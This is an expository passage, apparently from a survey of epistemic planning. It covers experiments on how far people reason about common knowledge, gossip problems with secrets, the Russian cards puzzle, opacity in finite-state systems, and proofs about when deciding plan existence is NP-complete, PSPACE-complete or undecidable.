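A plan that relies on people also has to allow for how far they reason about each other's knowledge. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested this with 802 people in a game called the Canteen Dilemma. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. Each player loses as little as 1 cent if both go to the canteen, as little as 2 cents if both go to their offices, and up to $9.21 if only one goes to the canteen.

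Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00, so the office is the safe choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and will choose the office for that reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, as in the puzzle with consecutive numbers, so the only risk-free strategy is for both to always choose the office.

Almost nobody played this way. About 90% went to the canteen at 8:40, and about half did at 8:50. The 680 people who played online could each have kept $9.80 of their initial $10 after ten rounds, but they kept $2.36 on average. They also did not learn to avoid the canteen, unlike the players in Camerer's experiment, who grew more cautious.

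Afterwards, the researchers asked players to name a time when it would be safe to go to the canteen if the two could agree on one beforehand. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly answered that no such time exists. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people stop after one, two or possibly three levels and then treat what they know as common knowledge. The players' choices are weaker evidence for this than their answers, because nearly everyone else went to the canteen at 8:20, so a perfect reasoner who arrived then would have done better to go there too.

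People respond to differences in knowledge when someone spells them out. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) gave participants a choice between a safe option and a riskier joint one. More tried the joint option when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger informed both or each learned them privately. In a 2019 replication with 247 people, 39% chose to work together at the first level of knowledge, 43% at the second, 55% at the third and 70% with common knowledge. Participants evidently distinguished the levels to some extent, but more than a third took the risk even at the lowest.

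*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found what looks like a much greater ability. Participants read about two people who had witnessed an event, such as a car crash, and rated how sure they were that one knew that the other knew, and so on. When the two had seen it together, average confidence was 76% at two levels of embedding and 73% at six. In a second study, which used videos, 90% of participants endorsed a statement with 18 levels when the event was public, compared with 18% when each person had seen it without the other's knowledge.

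Nobody works through 18 levels one by one. De Freitas and colleagues propose that people instead see that an event is public and infer that all the levels hold. This may explain why the experiments seem to disagree. The Canteen Dilemma contains no public event that settles whether both colleagues are early enough, so players have to count levels, which they do badly. If a plan needs two people to act together, it is therefore safer to tell them both in the same room than to send them a series of private confirmations.

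It is less clear whether deeper reasoning improves coordination. Bolander and colleagues cite experimental evidence that it may, but also work in which lower levels of reasoning do better. In the theoretical model in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (Ferreira, Santos and Pequito, 2021), coordination increases when agents reason through several levels, and also when they are biased towards optimism.

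How deeply people reason may also depend on whom they think they are dealing with. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play repeated games against artificial agents that reasoned to different depths. Those who thought they were playing another person beat the sophisticated agents, but those who thought they were gambling in a casino lost to them. People might likewise reason less deeply about a robot they see as a mere machine, so a robot's planner should not assume that a human partner will work out what the robot knows.

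## Telling some agents while keeping others ignorant

Some plans require an agent to stay ignorant, so a message that achieves one goal can prevent another. Cooper and colleagues studied this in the gossip problem by adding negative goals, such as keeping Anne from learning Bob's secret. They kept the rule that callers tell each other everything they know, so a successful plan never relies on a caller to withhold a secret.

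### Why secrets make gossip hard to plan

If every goal is for someone to know something, a planner can find a schedule in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task. If the goals can be achieved on the phone network, a standard schedule achieves them.

With negative goals, an extra call can violate one of them. Deciding whether any schedule of calls achieves all the goals is NP-complete, even at depth 1, where the goals concern only who knows which secret. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP.

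Gossip with negative goals is in NP because every solvable task has a short solution. Given any solution, the planner can keep one chain of calls that carried the news for each positive goal and delete the rest. With n people, each chain needs at most n − 1 calls per level of depth. No one learns anything new when calls are deleted, so the negative goals still hold. Ten people with five positive goals of depth 1 therefore need at most 45 calls, if the goals are reachable.

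Cooper and colleagues prove that the problem is as hard as any in NP by turning satisfiability problems into gossip tasks. Solving a satisfiability problem means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. For example, "(x or y) and not-x" is true if x is false and y is true. Its two clauses are "x or y" and "not-x".

In the gossip task, each clause has its own agent, and a message must reach all of these agents from another agent, the source. For each variable x there are two couriers, named x and not-x, and the source can phone both. A clause agent can phone only the couriers named in its clause, so the agent for "x or y" can phone x and y.

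So far, x and not-x could both deliver the message, which would make the variable both true and false. To prevent this, each variable also has a sender with a decoy secret and a receiver who has to learn it. These two can phone only the couriers x and not-x. The receiver must not learn the message, and the clause agents must not learn the decoy.

1. The decoy has to pass through one of the two couriers. Suppose it passes through x.
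2. If x already had the message when phoning the receiver, the receiver would learn it, which the goals forbid.
3. Courier x can therefore get the message only after that call. But x still knows the decoy, so any clause agent whom x then phones would learn the decoy, which the goals also forbid.
4. So x cannot deliver the message to any clause agent, and only not-x can. If the decoy passes through not-x instead, only x can deliver the message.

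A schedule must therefore choose x or not-x for each variable, and a clause agent gets the message only if the schedule has chosen a courier from its clause. So a schedule exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. In the example, eight calls are enough. The first four send the decoys through x and not-y. In the other four, the source phones not-x and y, who then phone the agents for "not-x" and "x or y". For the formula "x and not-x", the clause agents would need both couriers, so no schedule exists.

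Many individual tasks are still easy. In *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, Cooper, Herzig and colleagues used an ordinary planner to find a schedule in which five people learn all the secrets, except that Anne does not learn Bob's. Anne phones Carol, Dave and Erin, and then Erin phones Bob, Carol and Dave. This takes six calls, the same as the minimum for everyone to learn everything. The corresponding goal at depth 2 is impossible because Anne would have to know that Carol knows Bob's secret, and in this kind of gossip she cannot know that without having heard the secret herself.

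### Changing a secret after sharing it

Suppose Anne wants Bob's phone number but does not want him to have hers. If s_a and s_b are their numbers, the goal is K_a s_b ∧ ¬K_b s_a. If there are only two people, no sequence of calls achieves this, because the first call gives each the other's number. Cooper and colleagues solve the task by adding an action that changes an agent's own number, so Anne can call Bob, get his number, and then change hers.

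There are other solutions if the task allows them. Bob could send Anne a letter, or he could phone Carol, who then phones Anne.

When Anne changes her number, nobody else knows the new one, and nobody knows that anyone else knows it. Anyone who is supposed to have it needs another call, so the new action does not make planning easier in general. In the gossip task built from a formula, changing the message or a decoy after its delivery would undo a goal, so the problem remains NP-hard. It also remains in NP, because only the last change of each secret matters and a plan needs at most one change per person. The problem is therefore still NP-complete.

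Some special cases become easy. Cooper and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which secrets have to travel upwards but not downwards. Everyone at the lowest level phones everyone at the next level, who then change their own secrets before reporting to the level above. This works for passwords and phone numbers, but not for secrets their owners cannot change, such as a medical diagnosis.

### Knowing that someone else is ignorant

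In this version of gossip, a goal is either a chain such as K_b K_a s or the negation of a whole chain, such as ¬K_b K_a s. Negation cannot appear between two K's, so no goal can require Bob to know that Anne doesn't have the code (K_b ¬K_a s).

Even with a richer language, phone calls would rarely achieve such a goal. Suppose Bob tells Carol his secret and Anne never learns it. The planner tracks every call, so it can confirm that Anne doesn't know the secret, but Bob can't, because for all he knows Carol has since phoned Anne. He could be sure that Anne didn't know only before he had told anyone.

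To verify that Bob knows Anne is ignorant, a planner has to represent what Bob can rule out about her knowledge. Possible worlds can do this, but Cooper and colleagues, in the *Simple Account*, use a more compact description of a state. They list which "knows whether" statements are true in it, including nested ones such as Kw_b Kw_a s (Bob knows whether Anne knows whether s). Bob then knows that Anne does not know whether s exactly when Kw_b Kw_a s is true and Kw_a s is false.

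The planner also needs an action that makes Kw_b Kw_a s true while Anne is still ignorant. Bob must then keep watching her, so that he would notice if she learned the secret. A phone call cannot give him that ability, so callers in this system can report that someone else knows something, but not that they don't know it.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this kind of watching with an exam. A student wants to read the exam topic in the teacher's office without the teacher knowing. While the teacher is in her office, she knows whether he has read it, but once she leaves, she can't be sure that he hasn't. If she always locks the door behind her, the student has no plan that works. If the door can be open while she is out, the planner finds a four-step plan: the teacher opens the door, and the student goes in, reads the topic and leaves.

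The example needs an odd rule that forbids the teacher to leave if she has seen the student read the topic, because leaving would delete her knowledge that he has read it. This problem arises because one "knows whether" statement covers both her knowledge that he has read the topic, which should last, and her knowledge that he hasn't, which should expire once she stops watching.

Without nested statements, a planner would treat each agent's ignorance as known to everyone. Herzig (2020) points out in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Epistemic Planning* that if states record only which facts each agent can see, it is common knowledge who sees what. That assumption is wrong for private phone calls.

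Another restriction of the nested version is that an agent who knows "s or t" must know s or know t. The logic therefore cannot represent a message that narrows down the possibilities for a listener without settling any of them. Two people who want to exchange secrets in front of a third need this kind of message.

### The Russian cards problem

Seven cards are numbered from 0 to 6. Anne and Bob draw three each, and Carol gets the remaining one. Anne and Bob want to tell each other their cards, but they can speak only in public, and Carol must not learn who holds any card except her own. The puzzle appeared at the Moscow Mathematics Olympiad in 2000. Ordinary encryption would not solve the puzzle because it relies on calculations that would take an eavesdropper too long, and Carol can calculate without limit.

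There are 140 possible deals. Suppose Anne holds 0, 1 and 2 (012 for short), Bob holds 345 and Carol holds 6. van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and colleagues (2005), in *Model Checking Russian Cards*, used software to verify this solution:

1. Anne says, "My hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246."
2. Bob says, "Carol has card 6."

Bob learns Anne's hand from her announcement because every other hand on the list contains one of his cards. The same holds for any deal in which Anne's hand is on the list. Any two of the five hands share at most one card, so together they contain at least five different cards. Only four cards are outside Bob's hand, so at most one hand on the list can contain none of his cards.

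Carol can exclude only the hands that contain her own card.

| Carol's card | Hands that Anne may have, as far as Carol knows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 034, 056, 135 |
| 3 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 012, 034, 135 |

In every row, each card that Carol doesn't hold is in at least one of the hands and missing from at least one other, so she cannot tell whether Anne or Bob has it. From Bob's reply, Carol hears only what her own card is, but Anne learns that Bob must have 3, 4 and 5. The first announcement reduces the 140 deals to 20, and the second reduces them to 3, which Carol cannot tell apart.

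Anne has to plan without knowing which card Carol, the eavesdropper, holds. Engesser and colleagues restricted the first step to a list of five hands and the second to Bob naming Carol's card, then had their planner solve the puzzle from Anne's perspective. The resulting plan covers all four cards that Bob might name.

A shorter solution is for Anne to announce that the sum of her cards leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. All seven cards add up to 21, a multiple of 7. Bob adds Anne's 3 to his own total of 12 and gets 15, so Carol must have the 6, which brings the sum to 21. Five hands leave remainder 3, so this announcement also amounts to a list of five hands.

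### When the listener asks why Anne said it

Some exchanges leave Carol ignorant only by luck. Suppose Anne says, "I don't have card 6," and Bob replies, "Neither do I." They then know each other's hands, and Carol has learned nothing. But Anne did not know that Carol had card 6. She could equally have said that she didn't have card 4, and Carol would then have known that Bob had it. Anne's plan is therefore acceptable only if she knows in advance that Carol will stay ignorant.

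In *Keeping secrets with public communication* (2002), van Ditmarsch considers the announcement "I have 012, or I have none of these cards." Anne, who holds 0, 1 and 2, knows that Carol has one of the cards from 3 to 6. If Carol has 6, she will think that Anne has 012 or 345, and the other three cases are similar. Anne therefore knows that the statement itself will not tell Carol who holds any of the other cards. Even this is not enough, because Carol can also ask whether Anne would have taken the risk of saying it with a different hand.

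1. Carol has card 6, so after the announcement she thinks that Anne has 012 or 345.
2. If Anne had 345, she would have thought that Carol might have card 0.
3. Carol would then have concluded that Anne did not have 012 and so had none of these cards. She would have known that Bob had cards 1 and 2.
4. With 345, Anne could therefore not have been sure that her announcement was safe.
5. Carol assumes that Anne says only what she knows to be safe, so Anne must have 012.

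The announcement leaves 20 possible deals, and Carol is ignorant in 8 of them. Anne can be sure of Carol's ignorance in only 4 of these 8, and in all 4 Anne holds 012. Once Carol takes into account that Anne would make the announcement only if she were sure of this, Carol knows Anne's whole hand and therefore Bob's.

The five-hand list has no such weakness. It also leaves 20 deals, but Carol is ignorant in all of them, so learning that Anne wanted to be safe eliminates none. Van Ditmarsch makes this the definition of a safe communication. Write [φ]ψ for "after a public announcement of φ, ψ is true", and I_c for "Carol does not know who holds any card except her own". If Anne announces φ, the condition is

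K_a φ ∧ [K_a φ] C I_c

Anne must know φ when she announces it, and Carol's ignorance must be common knowledge afterwards. A planner has to check this after every announcement, because a check only at the end can miss an earlier failure. For example, Carol's ignorance is not common knowledge after Anne says "I don't have card 6", but it becomes so after Bob replies.

At the end of the exchange, it must also be common knowledge between Anne and Bob that they know each other's hands. Suppose Carol does not consider why Anne chose her words, and Bob replies, "I have 345, or I have none of these cards." Anne and Bob now know each other's hands. But if Anne announces that she knows Bob's hand, Carol learns the whole deal, because Anne would not know Bob's hand if she had 345.

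The same problem affects anonymous messages. In *Anonymous Public Announcements*, Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues (2025) found that a message can reveal more about its author if everyone knows that the author wants to stay anonymous. Readers can then rule out anyone the message would have exposed.

### Ignorant, but able to guess

Carol may not know where a card is but still be able to guess. After Anne reads out the list of five hands, Carol can narrow Anne's hand down to 012, 034 or 135. If these are equally likely, the probability that Anne has card 0 is two thirds, up from one half before the announcement. The goal that Carol not know who has card 0 is still met, but she could now win money by betting that Anne has it.

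A longer list can prevent this. Suppose Anne names seven hands: 012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236 and 245. Carol holds card 6, so she can exclude the three hands that contain it, which leaves 012, 034, 135 and 245. Each card from 0 to 5 is in exactly two of these, so if the four hands are equally likely, the probability that Anne holds any given one of those cards is still one half. Bob still learns Anne's hand, because any two hands on the list share only one card.

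This works because every pair of cards occurs together in the same number of hands, here one. Mathematicians call such a list of hands a 2-design. *Additional Constructions to Solve the Generalized Russian Cards Problem using Combinatorial Designs* (2014) shows that when Anne chooses among her possible announcements with equal probability, the perfectly secure strategies correspond exactly to sets of 2-designs. Because 2-designs can be hard to find for other numbers of cards, *A case study in almost-perfect security for unconditionally secure communication* (2015) proposes solutions that are much easier to construct and that limit how much the eavesdropper's guesses can improve.

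### Opacity

Anne and Bob can choose what they say, but a machine may reveal information just by running. Suppose a phone app sends one packet of data when its user checks the weather and two when the user looks up a diagnosis. Someone who can count the packets but not read them will know which the user did. If both actions sent one packet, the observer could not tell from the count.

Engineers call the second design opaque. They describe a system by its possible states and the events that move it between states. An intruder knows this description but can observe only some of the events. Some states are secret. The system has current-state opacity if every run that ends in a secret state looks the same to the intruder as some run that ends in a non-secret state.

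If runs are treated as possible worlds, as in Chandy and Misra's proof, opacity means that the intruder never knows that the system is in a secret state. Opacity is therefore a negative goal of depth 1 that must hold at all times. Like the goals in the card puzzle, it concerns certainty, not probability, so the intruder may still be able to guess.

### Hiding what the user knows

Sometimes the secret is that someone knows something. Cui, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *You Don't Know What I Know*, give the example of an investor gathering information about a stock. A rival who discovers that the investor now knows enough to buy can exploit this, even without knowing what the investor has found out.

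Their main example is a robot that crosses bridges and passes red and blue checkpoints. A central station has sensors at the bridges and the red checkpoints. The station sends the robot a command only when it knows that the robot is in a region with radio service. An intruder has sensors at the bridges and the blue checkpoints, and can intercept the command if it knows that the station knows the robot is in such a region.

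The robot can reach a region with service by crossing a single bridge. But the station and the intruder both observe the crossing, so the intruder knows that the station knows where the robot is. The robot can instead pass a red checkpoint, a blue one, a bridge and another red one. The station observes the sequence red, bridge, red, so it knows that the robot has service. The intruder observes only blue, bridge. For all the intruder knows, the robot could have passed a blue checkpoint, a red one and a bridge. The station would then have observed red, bridge, and could not have told whether the robot had service. The longer route therefore achieves a goal of depth 2, in which the station knows that the robot has service but the intruder does not know that the station knows.

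Cui and colleagues define this condition, high-order opacity, for a user (here the station) and an intruder. They specify what the user needs to know by a list T of pairs of states. Let X be the set of states that the system might be in, given what the user has observed. The user has sufficient knowledge if no pair from T can be formed from states in X:

(X × X) ∩ T = ∅

If T contains every pair of different states, the user has to know exactly which state the system is in. The list can also pair a state with itself. For the station, pairing each no-service region with itself is enough, because the condition then holds only if the station has ruled out all these regions.

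A system is high-order opaque if every run that leaves the user with sufficient knowledge looks the same to the intruder as some run that does not. The robot's system is not high-order opaque because taking the direct bridge reveals the station's knowledge to the intruder. A planner can still use the system safely because it needs only one good route, while the definition covers every run.

The definition also does not require the user to learn anything. A system whose user never learns anything would satisfy it, so a planner has to add the user's knowledge as a separate goal. The definition does not prevent the intruder from learning the system's state either, as long as the intruder cannot tell that the user knows it too.

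A further risk is that the definition assumes the intruder doesn't know how the robot chooses its route, although it knows the map and which sensors the station has. If the intruder knew that the robot always takes the four-step route, it could rule out the alternative explanation, just as Carol ruled out 345 in the card puzzle. It still wouldn't know whether the robot had already passed the last red checkpoint, but it might be able to guess from the elapsed time.

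### The cost of checking the second level

The obvious way to test high-order opacity is to build two automata, the second from the first. The first tracks which states the user considers possible. For a system with n states, there are up to 2ⁿ such sets. The second tracks which of these sets the intruder thinks might be the user's, so it can have up to 2^(2ⁿ) states. For n = 10, that limit has 309 digits.

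Cui and colleagues found a better method. The intruder knows that the user has sufficient knowledge only if, in every run that fits the intruder's observations, the user can tell apart all the pairs in T. So the method only needs to collect the pairs of states that the user might confuse in at least one of these runs. The system fails the test if some possible observation leads to a collection with no pair from T. There are at most 2^(n²) collections, which is a 31-digit number for n = 10.

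Checking high-order opacity is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory, even if the running time grows much faster. High-order opacity is in PSPACE because a single collection takes n² bits, and an algorithm can search through the collections without storing them all. It is also at least as hard as current-state opacity, which is PSPACE-complete. A test for current-state opacity becomes a test for high-order opacity if the user observes everything and T pairs each non-secret state with itself, because the user then has sufficient knowledge exactly when the state is secret. Checking what the intruder knows about the user's knowledge is therefore in the same complexity class as checking what it knows about the system.

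*High-order estimation-based properties and high-order observers for labeled finite-state automata* (2024) later extended the definition to a chain of any number of agents. It computes what the last agent knows about what the one before it knows, and so on down to the first agent's estimate of the state. It assumes that each agent knows which events all the agents before it can observe.

Cui and colleagues also left open how to hide that the user knew something at an earlier time. Even after the investor's information appears in the newspapers, for example, a regulator may ask whether he had it when he bought the stock.

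## When a plan's existence can be decided, and how depth raises the cost

The opacity tests always finish because the systems they examine have a fixed number of states, but planning with event models is not guaranteed to finish. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the two generals. Each general has one action, sending the messenger across the valley. The only facts are whether A will attack and where the messenger is. The initial state has two worlds, and each delivered message adds one because its sender has to allow for the messenger's capture. After 17 messages the state has 19 worlds, and it can keep growing forever.

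In ordinary planning, p facts allow at most 2^p states, so a planner can check every state it can reach and report that no plan exists if none meets the goal. When there are infinitely many states, a planner can try every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. This search finds a plan if there is one, but otherwise it never stops. The plan existence problem is decidable for a class of tasks if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, even when no plan exists.

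### Two kinds of depth

Goals and preconditions both have a depth, and the two depths have very different effects. The generals' goal can have depth 17 even if every precondition is a plain fact, such as "A will attack and the messenger is with him". In the puzzle with consecutive numbers, Anne can say "I do not know your number" only if she does not know it, so the action has a precondition of depth 1 whatever the goal is. Postconditions can also mention knowledge, for example if a light comes on exactly when Bob knows the code.

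Two states agree to depth h if the same statements of depth h or less are true in both. If all preconditions and postconditions are factual, two states that agree to depth h still agree to depth h after the same action. This is because the facts at a new world (w, e) depend only on e and the facts at w, and whether an event can occur at a neighbouring world depends only on the facts there. A planner with a goal of depth n can therefore treat states that agree to depth n as the same state.

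This argument fails when preconditions are about knowledge. If they have depth m, the planner has to look m links further to find out which events can occur at a world. To be sure that two states will agree to depth n after L actions, it needs them to agree to depth n + Lm at the start, and this depth grows without limit as plans get longer. In the number puzzle, the goal that Anne knows that Bob knows her number has depth 2, but whether her sentence achieves it depends on whether the world (1,0), three links from the actual one, is still there.

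### Counting the states a goal can tell apart

At depth 0, only the facts at the actual world matter, so p facts give 2^p distinguishable states. At depth h + 1, a state is determined by these facts and, for each agent, by which kinds of world the agent's links reach, where two worlds are of the same kind if they agree to depth h. If there are N_h kinds, each agent has 2^(N_h) possible sets of them. With a agents, this gives

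N_0 = 2^p

N_(h+1) = 2^p × (2^(N_h))^a = 2^(p + a·N_h)

The count covers all kinds of links, including those of agents with false or inconsistent beliefs. Many of these combinations are impossible in S5. If s is the only fact and Anne and Bob are the only agents, S5 allows just eight possibilities at depth 1, because s is true or false and each agent either knows whether s is true or doesn't.

| Depth | Any links | S5 links |
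|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 2^65, about 3.7 × 10^19 | 128 |
| 3 | 2^(2^66 + 1) | 2^31, about 2.1 billion |

With factual preconditions and postconditions, these numbers also limit the length of plans. A plan that passes through two states that agree up to the depth of the goal can skip the actions between them. In the S5 example, if any plan reaches a goal of depth 2, some plan reaches it in at most 127 actions. A planner that has tried all plans up to that length without success can conclude that no plan exists.

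The generals example shows how this works when the states never stop growing. Suppose the goal, which has depth 1, is for B to know both that A will attack and that the messenger is back with A. The state after the third message agrees to depth 1 with the state after the first, so further messages lead only to situations the planner has already checked. The planner can then conclude that the goal is unreachable.

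The number 2^p is already exponential in the number of facts, and each level of the goal adds another exponential. Quan Yu, Ximing Wen and Yongmei Liu proved the corresponding bound on time in 2013, as Bolander reports. With factual preconditions, (n + 1)-fold exponential time is enough to decide whether a plan exists for a goal of depth n. For depth 1, this means 2 to a power that is itself exponential in the size of the task. This is an upper bound, so deep goals may need less time.

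Another proof of decidability, which Bolander and colleagues present in detail, represents each possible history as a word made up of an initial world and the events that followed. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can check such a word by keeping track of the current facts. Another automaton can read two histories side by side and check whether an agent can tell them apart. Combining such automata according to the goal formula produces one that accepts exactly the plans that work. A planner can use it to decide whether a plan exists, find a shortest one, and determine whether there are infinitely many.

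### When actions only inform

If preconditions are factual and no action changes any fact, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough however deep the goal is. Bolander and colleagues attribute this result to Tristan Charrier, Bastien Maubert and François Schwarzentruber. It depends on two properties of such actions.

First, their order doesn't matter. Suppose the goal is for Anne and Bob both to know s without either knowing that the other does. The planner can inform each of them privately, in either order, and the resulting states satisfy the same statements.

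The second is that repeating an action eventually stops making a difference. An action's size is the number of events, links and preconditions in its description. For a goal of depth d, no action has to occur more times than its size to the power d, so an action of size 10 never has to occur more than 1,000 times for a goal of depth 3. The planner only has to choose how many times each action occurs, and these numbers are short in binary. It can then check the goal without writing out the final state, which might be enormous.

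Neither property helps in the number puzzle. Its announcements change no facts, but their preconditions mention knowledge, so their order matters.

### How researchers found the limits

Researchers prove that a planning problem is undecidable by taking a problem that no algorithm can solve and translating it into planning tasks. An algorithm that always decided whether a plan exists would then solve that problem too.

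In 2011, Bolander and Andersen gave the first proof that planning with event models is undecidable. They encoded Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, as planning tasks. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will eventually stop. Their tasks had three agents and relied on actions that change facts, much as a computer writes symbols to its memory. It was therefore still possible that planning was decidable when actions could only inform agents.

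Aucher and Bolander proved in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013) that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists, even with only two agents who have S5 knowledge. They encoded two-counter machines as planning problems, representing the number in each counter by the length of a chain of worlds. Actions lengthen or shorten a chain by one world without changing any fact. But the preconditions must distinguish worlds by their distance from the end of the chain, so their depth grows with the length of the machine's program.

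Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber reduced this to depth 2 in 2016. They gave each line of the program its own world and marked the current line by giving its world an outgoing link, instead of using the length of a chain to record the current line.

If actions can change facts, depth 1 is enough for undecidability. Bolander and colleagues explain why greater depth adds nothing here. A planner can store the answer to "does Anne know s?" as a new fact, then use that fact in the next action to determine whether Bob knows that Anne knows s. Any task can be rewritten in this way so that either all preconditions have depth at most 1 and all postconditions are factual, or all preconditions are factual and all postconditions have depth at most 1.

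This left one case open in 2020, in which preconditions have depth 1 and no facts change. Bolander and colleagues came close to settling it by proving that plan existence is undecidable if a task can combine public announcements of depth 1 with purely factual actions, including ones that change facts.

### The proof for depth 1 without factual change

*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, published in April 2026 by Antonis Achilleos of Reykjavik University, shows that the open case is undecidable too. The proof translates Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle about domino-like blocks. Each block has one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. The question is whether some row of blocks, with repeats allowed, reads the same along the top as along the bottom. For example, if block A has 0 above 01 and block B has 10 above 0, the row AB is a match because it reads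 010 both times. No algorithm can answer the question for every set of blocks, because there is no general limit on how long the row may have to be.

In the planning task, a plan first builds a row of blocks and then checks it. The actual world is the root of two paths of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom string. Each path ends in a loop of two worlds, one marked 0 and the other marked 1. Each of these worlds links to itself and to the other, so following the links can spell out any string.

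Each block has an action that adds it to the row. For every bit on the block, the action contains an event that can occur only at the loop world with the same bit. The product update pairs this world with the event to form a new world at the end of the path. The events for a string are linked in a line, so the new worlds are too. Other events copy the existing path and attach a new copy of the loop to the path's new end, so the next block can be added.

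Once the row is complete, another action removes the loops. The plan then prunes both paths from the end, one bit at a time, using one action to remove a 0 and another to remove a 1. For the row AB, the whole plan has six actions.

| Action | Top path afterwards | Bottom path afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add block A | 0 | 01 |
| Add block B | 010 | 010 |
| Remove the loops | 010 | 010 |
| Remove a 0 | 01 | 01 |
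| Remove a 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove a 0 | empty | empty |

The hard part is keeping track of all this when preconditions can reach only one link ahead and facts never change. Achilleos adds marker worlds to do this. A world is the last on its path if it has a link to the "end" marker and none to the "loop" marker, which a precondition of depth 1 can check. While the plan is still adding blocks, the root has a link to a "first stage" marker. Removing the loops also removes this marker, and because the product update never restores a lost link, the plan cannot go back and add more blocks.

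Mistakes are permanent for the same reason. If the plan calls for removing a 0 from both paths but one ends in 1 or is already empty, the last world on that path stays and loses its link to a "not failed" marker. The goal requires that the plan has used at least one block, that both paths are empty and that neither has failed. A plan can therefore reach the goal exactly when the blocks have a match. The goal has only depth 2, so restricting planners to shallow goals would not make the problem decidable.

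This version has a single agent whose links can point in any direction, which Achilleos describes as probably not very realistic. With S5 knowledge, links run both ways, so a path would have no direction, and links in a row would merge into one. The two-agent version solves this by alternating between the two agents' links, with a separator world after each bit. The plan must also remove the separators, so the example takes nine actions.

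### One agent who knows what it doesn't know

The exception is a single agent with negative introspection. If its knowledge follows S5, every world it considers possible is linked to every other, and worlds with the same facts count as one, so the state is a set of combinations of facts. An action that only informs can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, so a plan needs at most as many useful actions as there are worlds at the start. Deciding whether a plan exists is then NP-complete, as it is for gossip with negative goals.

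Without negative introspection, plan existence is undecidable even for a single agent, even if everything it knows is true and it always knows what it knows. Aucher and Bolander had already found that negative introspection makes the same difference when preconditions are deeper. With two agents, negative introspection doesn't make the problem decidable, since each can still be uncertain about what the other knows.

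### Ways back to decidability

The simplest remedy is to limit the length of the plan. Deciding whether a plan of at most L actions exists is PSPACE-complete, whatever the depth of the preconditions. This result assumes that L is written in unary, so a limit of 1,000 adds 1,000 symbols to the task instead of four. That is reasonable for a planner that has to store the plan anyway. If the planner finds no plan within the limit, a longer one may still exist.

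Another remedy is to allow only separable actions, in which the preconditions of any two events contradict each other. At most one event can then occur at each world, so the state never grows. If the actions also change no facts, each one either removes worlds or links or has no effect, so useful plans are short and the problem is NP-complete. If the actions can change facts, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. Both results hold for preconditions of any depth.

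Public announcements are separable because they have only one event. Bob reading the slip while Anne watches is also separable, since one event requires s and the other requires ¬s. But if Anne suspects nothing, the model must also include the event in which Bob leaves the slip alone. That event can happen whether s is true or false, so the action is not separable. The restriction to separable actions therefore suits open communication better than secrecy.

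Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, restrict what agents can know of each other instead. They add an axiom called commutativity to S5:

K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i φ

If Anne knows that Bob knows something, Bob must also know that Anne knows it. In a drawing, any world reachable by Bob's link followed by Anne's must then also be reachable by Anne's link followed by Bob's. The links in a long chain can therefore be reordered so that all of Anne's come first, and in S5 several links in a row for the same agent are equivalent to one. With two agents, every reachable world is at most two links away, and with n agents at most n. This limits the size of the states and makes plan existence decidable. With two agents, K_a K_b s also amounts to common knowledge of s.

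Burigana and colleagues recommend the axiom for cooperative groups whose members act and communicate in the open. It still allows some secrets, since it holds both in the two-dot drawing, where Anne knows that Bob has read the slip, and in the four-world state, where even his reading it is secret. But the generals' first message breaks it. When B receives the order, he knows that A knows it, but A does not know that B knows it. Burigana and colleagues accept a plan only if every state along the way satisfies the axiom, so a planner would reject the generals' plan even if it achieved the goal.

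Weaker versions allow more. One of them requires agents' knowledge to commute only after b rounds:

(K_i K_j)^b φ → (K_j K_i)^b φ

With b = 2, the generals can exchange two messages, but a third would break the axiom. The problem remains decidable for every b with two agents, but is undecidable for every b greater than 1 with three or more. Another version of the axiom allows any sequence of a fixed number of different agents to be reordered, which keeps the problem decidable for groups of any size. Burigana and colleagues also show that two existing planning systems satisfy the original axiom when their operators stand for knowledge. This settled an open question by proving that planning is decidable in one of them, the knowledge version of a system called mA*.

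| Preconditions | Factual change | Further restriction | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | None | None | PSPACE-complete |
| Factual | Depends only on facts | None | Decidable, in (n + 1)-fold exponential time for goals of depth n |
| Factual | May depend on knowledge (depth 1) | None | Undecidable |
| Depth 1 | None | One agent with negative introspection | NP-complete |
| Depth 1 | None | None | Undecidable |
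| Depth 1 | Depends only on facts | None | Undecidable |
| Any depth | Allowed | Limited plan length | PSPACE-complete |
| Any depth | None | Separable actions | NP-complete |
| Any depth | Allowed | Separable actions | PSPACE-complete |
| Any depth | Allowed | S5 with commutativity | Decidable |

### Worst cases and typical tasks

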